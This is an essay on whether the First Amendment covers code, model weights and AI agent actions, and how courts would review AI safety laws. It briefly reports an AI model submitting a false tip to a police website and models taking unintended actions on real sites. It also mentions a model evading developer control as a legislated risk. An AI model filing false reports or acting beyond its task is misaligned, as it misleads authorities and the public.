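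The court distinguished three audiences for code. A programmer who gives instructions to a computer is never engaged in protected speech. A programmer who communicates with an ordinary user through a program may be, depending on whether the user is supposed to think about the message or just follow it. A programmer who shows code to another programmer is speaking, and the court accepted that experienced programmers can read even object code. Corley's posting of DeCSS therefore had a speech component, but the court found that the law applied to DeCSS only because the program could make a computer unlock a DVD. It compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys that applied even to keys with a slogan on them, and reviewed the law under intermediate scrutiny.

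Corley argued that DeCSS was like a blueprint or a recipe. The judges replied that a cook must understand a recipe and decide to use it, while a program needs only a click. This difference is real, though a person still has to click. The trial judge had acknowledged that, but he thought people were certain to use such a program once it was online. His reasoning depends on a prediction about what recipients will do, as would an argument for banning a murder manual. Volokh's test in *Speech as Conduct* supports *Corley* better, because the program unlocks the disc whether or not anyone learns from it or is persuaded by it.

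The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of the same statute in two rulings on a suit by Matthew Green, a computer scientist who looks for security flaws, and Andrew Huang, an inventor. Huang wanted to sell a device for saving and editing video streams, but it would have exposed almost any streamed video to copying. In 2022 the court refused to block enforcement against him because the law was aimed at unlocking works and supplying the tools to do so, rather than at what code expresses. Green had planned a book about getting past access controls, and the court concluded that the ban on tools did not cover it.

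The plaintiffs then tried to have the law struck down entirely, arguing that teachers and filmmakers often need to break a digital lock before they can lawfully use a clip. The court rejected this facial challenge in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024). Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that breaking a digital lock is not inherently expressive and that people often do it for reasons unrelated to expression, such as repairing a smart alarm clock. She accepted the government's comparison to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores, a comparison Minnesota has since used against xAI. She also concluded that even if unlocking a film is sometimes a protected step in making a new one, the law would pass intermediate scrutiny in the plaintiffs' examples.

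### *Defense Distributed* and purely functional code

These decisions left open whether some code is outside the First Amendment altogether. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held, in an opinion by Judge Cheryl Krause, that some is. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing such files for the state's residents. That November, the legislature made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The company now screens out unlicensed people in the state, and it sued with a gun-rights group whose members want the files.

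Krause agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that a court may not assume it does, because all code is functional and some of it is only functional. People who claim First Amendment rights must show that the law burdens a particular use of code that communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose, use or intent.

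She rejected Martin's comparison to a musical score because playing or composing music is always expressive, and a score cannot perform a task merely because someone has written it. She also argued that code can teach people something without being speech, borrowing law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to rob a bank. She thought code was more like the navigation charts that the Ninth Circuit distinguished from the mushroom guide in *Winter*.

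To decide whether code is covered, a court in the Third Circuit must now consider:

- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint lacked the facts the court needed to answer these questions. The company listed file types and said that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract." It did not explain what each kind of file contained, how people used it, or which files the law restricted. Some, such as text files about federal gun statutes, plainly fell outside the ban. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add these facts, but it declined. The Third Circuit therefore never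 decided whether files for printing guns are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would survive if they are.

The company has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that Krause considered the code's function too early. Courts first treat threats and incitement as speech, then ask whether the government may punish the harm they do. On that view, what code can do affects how far the government may regulate it, as Martin held in *Junger*, but never whether the First Amendment applies. They add that the gun files do not run by themselves, since a person also needs other software, equipment, materials and judgment to print a gun. According to the petition, a federal court in Florida adopted Krause's list two weeks after her ruling and refused temporary relief in another case because the pleadings did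 not supply the facts.

The two appeals courts do conflict, but the conflict makes less difference than the petition suggests. Even if a court holds that the First Amendment covers the code, the government can still win under intermediate scrutiny, as it did in the DVD and streaming cases. The conflict matters most when the government has a weak or suspicious reason for a law. If officials banned a privacy app because they disliked the dissidents who used it, under *Junger* they would have to produce evidence of a real harm, at least for the app's source code. Under *Defense Distributed*, they might not have to unless someone first showed that the code expressed something. But a broad reading of *Junger* would require courts to apply First Amendment scrutiny to a safety rule for car brake software.

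The Supreme Court has shown some interest in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184. According to the docket, New Jersey waived its right to respond in September, but the Court asked for a response anyway. The state filed its opposition on November 25, and as of early December the justices had not said whether they would take the case. They could take it without reaching the question about code, because the petition first asks them to resolve a dispute between two appeals courts over whether the suit belongs in Texas or New Jersey. The thin complaint is another reason to wait for a different case, since the justices would have to discuss First Amendment coverage without knowing much about the files.

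### One line of code in three settings

A single example makes the decisions easier to compare. In SQL, a language for managing databases, the command `DROP TABLE customers;` deletes a table of customer records.

If a textbook prints a line of code to warn students about it, the First Amendment covers that line as it covers the rest of the page. Even the export rules challenged in *Junger* did not apply to printed code.

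Suppose instead that a programmer emails the line to a colleague. If she is explaining how the company lost its records, her email is speech under *Corley*, and she could easily show an expressive use under *Defense Distributed*. If she hides the line in a file that runs when he opens it, he learns nothing from it, and the file works like a booby trap. Krause gave viruses and ransomware as examples of code that legislatures can restrict without automatically violating the Constitution.

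Finally, she runs the line on her employer's live database without permission. She is now communicating only with a computer, and under *Corley* such communication is never protected. A law against damaging computer systems would apply to her for the same reason it would apply if she had smashed the server with a hammer. She could not rely on *Junger* either, because she isn't exchanging ideas with anybody.

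An AI model can produce the same line in any of these settings. If a chatbot displays it in reply to a question about SQL, a court must address whether AI output is speech. If an agent sends it to the database, that question hardly matters, because even a human who typed the command would have no First Amendment defense. A court would still have to decide whether the developer, the user or someone else is responsible for the deletion.

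### Are model weights speech?

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model turns inputs into outputs. A company that releases them lets other people run and modify the model on their own computers. No court has decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights.

The argument against First Amendment coverage for model weights is that nobody writes or reads them. A training process sets the numbers automatically, and a person who looked through them would learn almost nothing about what the model can do. By contrast, source code is covered in *Junger* because programmers use it to communicate, and experts could at least read the object code in *Corley*. Most of Krause's factors also point against covering weights, since people normally give weights to a computer to make it do something.

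Supporters of First Amendment coverage can reply with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies collected records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, and data companies sold them to drug manufacturers, whose salespeople used them to tailor their pitches. Vermont restricted the sale and use of these records for marketing, and the Supreme Court struck the law down, writing that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech." Nobody composed those records as a message either. Supporters can argue that if a table of prescriptions counts as speech, so does a file of numbers that holds what a model has learned from millions of documents.

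Defense Distributed made a similar argument about its gun files, and Krause rejected it. She pointed out that the sentence in *Sorrell* was not necessary to the result. The Court had said there was a strong argument that the records were speech, but it decided the case on the assumption that they were a mere commodity. Vermont lost because it had singled out drug marketers to suppress a message it disliked. She read *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), which protected the disclosure of an illegally recorded phone call about union negotiations, just as narrowly, because the people who passed on the recording wanted others to hear what the callers had said.

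Krause's reading of *Sorrell* is persuasive. Weights also differ from the prescription records in that case because a salesperson could read a record and learn what a doctor prescribed, while hardly anyone learns anything from weights except by running the model. But her approach does not exclude weights in every case. Some researchers study weights to learn how models work, and a university lab that published them for that purpose could describe an expressive use in its complaint. A company that released the same file so that customers could run a coding assistant would have a harder time doing so.

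Users could also argue that a model helps them speak, even if the weights are not themselves expressive. A campaign that runs a model to draft leaflets resembles the filmmaker in *Green* who unlocks a clip for a new film. Pillard's answer to the filmmaker would then apply to the campaign too, and a restriction aimed at what the model can do would probably face intermediate scrutiny at most. A law that banned weights because lawmakers disliked the political views in the model's output would be different. *Sorrell* is most useful there, because Vermont's purpose mattered to the Court even when it assumed the records were only a commodity.

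### Sorting the actions of AI agents

An agent often carries out a task in dozens of separate steps, and a court would have to look at each step that a law restricts. The most useful question, which Volokh asks about people, is whether the harm comes from the words informing or persuading somebody.

Changing files and entering computer systems are the clearest examples of conduct. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under federal and California laws against unauthorized access to computers. The suit concerns the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit soon paused it. Her ruling depended on whether Amazon's or the customer's permission counts, not on free speech. A speech defense would be weak anyway, because these laws apply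 even to an intruder who says nothing. Perplexity could argue that its agent gathers information for customers, but Pillard rejected a similar argument in *Green*, writing that the right to read does not guarantee access to everything a reader might want.

Placing an order or accepting a contract uses words to change what people owe one another. When an agent sends "I accept" to a seller, its user may have to pay. Greenawalt and Volokh both place such agreements outside the First Amendment. Nearly every state has adopted a uniform act under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. A state that limited how much an agent could spend without its user's approval would be regulating purchases, and would probably need only a rational basis for the limit.

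A false report is harder to classify. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in October. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. A false tip does harm because an officer may believe it, even though filling in a web form may look like conduct. If an agent had crashed the site with thousands of blank forms, the harm would not have depended on any message.

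A law against false tips is therefore content-based as applied, but this does not make it invalid. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on lying about military medals, but the lead opinion distinguished that ban from laws against lying to government officials. Proving fault is the greater difficulty, because laws against false reports typically punish people who know the report is false, and it is unclear who knew that here. A prosecutor could not easily show that anyone at Anthropic did, and the police complained that the company took two months to detect and report the tip. No court has ruled on a case like this.

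Political posts are at the other end of the range. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University has raised a hypothetical ban on autonomous AI electioneering. A state might defend such a ban as a rule about conduct, because it would restrict using an agent that acts without a person approving each message. But the ban would apply to a post urging people to vote for a candidate and not to one recommending a restaurant, so it would be content-based on its face under *Reed*. Its supporters presumably worry about what such posts will persuade voters to do, and the First Amendment gives governments the least room to regulate that kind of harm.

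If a state banned autonomous electioneering by AI agents, its best defense would be that nobody is speaking when an agent chooses its own words. This is plausible for an agent that starts campaigning when its user only asked it to manage a calendar. It is much weaker if a volunteer tells an agent to argue for a candidate's housing plan every day until the election, since she chose the message and the agent only worked out the wording. Voters who read the posts would also have a First Amendment claim as listeners. A limit on how many posts any automated account may publish in an hour, whatever their subject, would resemble a noise limit on a bullhorn and probably get intermediate scrutiny. No court has ruled on a ban on autonomous electioneering, or on whether an agent's posts are its user's speech.

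## Which AI safety rules can survive a First Amendment challenge?

A legislature that fears a particular misuse of AI can usually write its rule in several ways, and the wording largely determines which test a court will apply. Suppose a state wants to keep AI systems from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It could order AI companies to do any of these things:

- publish the results of tests that measure how much help their models can give
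- stop their models from giving answers that would help
- hold back a model until tests show that it cannot give such help
- check the customer and the order before an AI agent buys certain laboratory materials

So far, states that regulate the most capable models have mostly made companies publish information.

### Laws that make developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on companies that take in more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a safety framework explaining how the company tests for catastrophic risks, what results would make it take precautions, and how it protects its model weights from theft. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that covers the model's intended uses and summarizes its risk assessment. It must also follow its framework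 and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law adds a yearly independent audit, starting in January 2028. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The law firm Akerman explains that the law covers the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys over $1 billion of property. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, but harm based on publicly accessible information does not.

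Laws like these compel speech, even if a company has to publish only facts about its own product. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three tests that courts choose among when reviewing them. The easiest for the government to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to mention the costs. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement reasonably relates to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure rules that they review under this test.

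*Central Hudson* (1980) struck down New York's ban on advertisements promoting electricity use and established a form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. If the required statement is not commercial speech, courts generally apply strict scrutiny. Judges disagree about where commercial speech ends and whether *Zauderer* applies only to rules that prevent deception. Courts have also applied *Zauderer* to warnings about cigarettes, sugar and cell phone radiation.

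### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

An early AI case involves another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train a model, covering twelve topics that include the sources and size of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that California was unconstitutionally forcing it to speak.

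On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of his reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between companies' models. xAI argued that the state wanted to expose biased data and so influence what models say. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. He saw nothing political in a customer wanting to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data.

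Bernal was inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial. He applied *Central Hudson* anyway, because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But evidence might still show that they have little value, or that California demands more than it needs. xAI had therefore shown only a "distinct possibility" of winning, and a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood. He did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

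The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal over AB 2013 on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law remains in force, and the trial court has paused its proceedings. xAI wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny, while California wants a milder test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, argued in a July brief that AB 2013 is equivalent to an ingredient label and should get *Zauderer* review. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The question is fair because the statute's list of topics is open-ended.

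A broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who worked on the nonprofit's brief, told Transformer that he expected the courts to favor California. But even a ruling that adopted Bernal's test would give companies a better basis for suing than *Zauderer* does.

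### Is a risk assessment a fact or an opinion?

The companies' best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit suggested that the state could make a company disclose its existing moderation policies. But it found that this law made companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics," so it applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement.

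Akerman distinguishes the Illinois law by arguing that no one seems to dispute the importance of having a policy against catastrophic risks. This is convincing for biological weapons but less so for another risk the law lists, a model evading its developer's control, because people publicly disagree about how likely that is.

Another Ninth Circuit decision from 2024 may be a bigger problem for the states. It blocked a California law that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law required them "to opine on and mitigate" the risk of harmful content. SB 53 likewise makes companies assess a risk and explain how they reduce it. The states can reply that deciding which posts would harm a child means judging other people's ideas, while deciding whether a model could help someone make a weapon is mostly a technical matter. This reply is sound but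 incomplete, because the Ninth Circuit has also struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, on the grounds that scientists disagreed about the danger, and scientists also disagree about the dangers of AI.

A risk assessment usually contains both facts and opinions. A model's score of 60 correct answers on 100 test questions about biological weapons is a fact, while the company's conclusion that the risk is low is an opinion. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and not to make businesses adopt the government's view of a contested issue. SB 53 largely avoids imposing the government's view, since each company describes its own methods and conclusions. A required label, worded by the state, saying that a model could help kill thousands would be much harder to defend.

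A duty to publish test methods and scores would therefore probably satisfy *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*. It is most vulnerable on whether the reports are commercial speech. Bernal relied on the idea that customers compare models, but someone who wants a chatbot to draft emails has little reason to compare models' biological weapons risks, and the people at risk are mostly not customers. If a court decided for this reason that the reports were not commercial speech, the law would have to survive strict scrutiny. Preventing mass death is plainly a compelling interest, and the state cannot publish results that only the company has. In *NIFLA*, by contrast, California could have advertised its own health services instead of making pregnancy centers do it. A judge might still ask why a confidential report to a regulator would not be enough.

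The Illinois audits raise another problem because a company must publish an outsider's findings about its failures. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that undercut a company's own message. But Illinois does not dictate what the auditor concludes, and public companies have long had to publish audited accounts.

### Forbidding dangerous answers

Publishing a bad test result does not keep a dangerous model off the market. California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His veto message criticized the bill's focus on the largest models and did not rely on the First Amendment. The version the state senate passed would have required a developer to certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility that its model had certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping to create biological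 weapons that could cause mass casualties. A developer that could not certify this would have had to take precautions against misuse.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends the bill because it targets what models do. The article argues that a limit on releasing weights restricts a capability rather than a message, like the ban on DVD-unlocking code in *Corley*. It also agrees with Salib that a chatbot's answers are not anyone's expression. It concludes that courts should apply intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient standard, and compares the bill to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies.

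The comparison works better for some dangers than for others. An agent that breaks into a power company's computers does harm whether or not anyone reads its output. But a model that explains how to make a weapon does harm only when somebody reads the explanation and follows it. To decide whether the model passes a safety test, an examiner has to judge the content of its answers, whereas a fire inspector does not need to know whose effigy is burning. Under Volokh's rule, the limit would be content-based as applied, even if the statute mentioned only "capabilities."

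Lawfare's article has two replies. The first is that nobody is speaking, a question the court in *Garcia* left open. The second is that the Supreme Court already lets governments restrict very dangerous speech, such as speech integral to a crime. *Chiles* limits that exception to words bound up with a separate offense. Making a biological weapon is an offense, but a student who only asks about one out of curiosity has not committed it.

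*Rice v. Paladin* helps governments more. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy of crime, not detailed instructions from a publisher who means to assist criminals. It compared the publisher of the murder manual to a person who aids and abets a killing. But the judges accepted that the First Amendment might require proof of intent, so that publishers would not be liable merely for foreseeing that some reader would misuse a book. Congress included a similar limit in a 1999 law against teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction. The law applies only if the teacher intends the lesson to further a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans to commit one.

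If a state modeled a ban on dangerous answers on the 1999 law, the ban would probably survive, but it would seldom apply, because a company rarely knows what one user among millions is planning. A ban that did not require intent or knowledge would cover many more cases. If AI output is speech, this broader ban would probably face strict scrutiny. It might pass, since the Court in *Humanitarian Law Project* upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even though it treated that ban as content-based. The state would improve its chances by exempting public information, as Illinois does in its definition. Without that exemption, a judge will want to know why a chatbot may not provide information that is available in a library book. If courts decide that AI output is not speech, the ban would face a much milder test.

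### Permission before release

A rule that forbids a company to release a model until it passes a test could also be a prior restraint, which courts view with special suspicion. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said the government could stop publication only in exceptional cases, such as to keep troop ships' sailing dates secret in wartime. In 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Court has allowed some licensing of films, but *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) requires the censor to act quickly and go to court to defend a refusal.

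Governments have more power to restrict the speech of people who agreed to keep secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publication. A company that accepted classified information to test its models might have to make a similar promise. The law is less settled for private research. In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, even though its author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the order was constitutional.

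SB 1047 avoided some of these problems by letting developers certify their own models instead of waiting for an official's approval. Even Lawfare's defense of the bill concedes that California could not reject certificates without reading them, or set standards that no one could meet. If a court accepts that weights are not speech, a state could require approval in advance, as the federal government does for new drugs. No court has decided yet whether weights are speech, so a careful legislature would include definite standards, a short deadline and a right to prompt review in the law.

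A national security rationale would strengthen the government's case, as it did in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had barred companies from distributing TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law without dissent. It accepted Congress's concern that China could collect data on 170 million American users, and did not require the government to wait until that harm occurred. The government could ask courts to give the same deference to a prediction by Congress that an untested model would help terrorists.

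*TikTok* does not fit a biological-weapons rule exactly, because collecting data is harmful whatever users post, while the danger here lies in what the model tells them. The Court also called its ruling narrow and did not rely on the government's other argument, that China might manipulate what Americans saw. And a state legislature cannot expect the deference that Congress gets on national security. A federal rule that set clear standards for releasing a model would probably get intermediate scrutiny and pass, but a state rule that let officials hold back a model because they disliked its answers would probably fail.

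### Screening what agents buy

A rule is most likely to survive if it doesn't regulate an AI's answers at all. If an agent orders laboratory materials for a user, a rule that makes the company check the user's identity and the purpose of the order regulates a purchase. It resembles the federal law that makes pharmacies check identification and keep a record when they sell certain cold medicines that can be used to make methamphetamine. The company would have to ask questions and keep records, but that speech is incidental to the sale, like the emails in the law schools' case. A court would probably require only a rational basis for the rule.

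A badly drafted rule could still lose this advantage. If it made companies search users' conversations and report anyone who had discussed germ warfare, it would burden historians and novelists because of what they said. The rule could avoid this by applying to the order itself, whoever placed it and whatever they had talked about. But it would then cover only purchases made through agents, so someone could still get the instructions from a chatbot and buy the materials elsewhere.

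### Bans on development

A government could also forbid companies to build dangerous systems. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill, not yet law, that would ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Individuals who violated the ban could get up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules for it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill also covers possessing and funding banned systems, and it applies to any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research.

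The government would argue that training a model is conduct. A company runs chips in a data center to adjust a set of numbers, and Congress wants to stop it because of what the finished system could do. This is close to *O'Brien*, where the government's interest in draft cards had nothing to do with the protester's message.

AI companies would answer that training is a step in making speech, and that a government cannot avoid the First Amendment by regulating an earlier step. Buying ink and paper is also conduct, but in *Minneapolis Star* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper that only a few newspapers had to pay. The tattoo parlor ruling that FIRE cites also supports the companies.

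These precedents help the companies less than they might seem to. Minnesota's tax applied only to publications, whereas in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) the Court applied no First Amendment scrutiny when New York closed a bookstore because people were using it for prostitution. A development ban falls between the two because it would restrict a tool that people use to write, but for a reason that applies equally to a system that only operates machinery. Courts would probably assume that the First Amendment applies and use intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok*.

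The scope of the ban would then matter most. Reason points out that, by the sponsors' account, current models can automate research and hack into computers, which is another listed trait. The bill could therefore take away systems that people now use to write and find information, which would burden far more speech than a ban on systems nobody has built. Casar has also called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. That bill would be easier to defend because companies could keep offering chatbots to the public. A bill that banned models for being able to change voters' minds would be much harder to defend, because the government would be stopping a company from training a model based on what people might come to believe.
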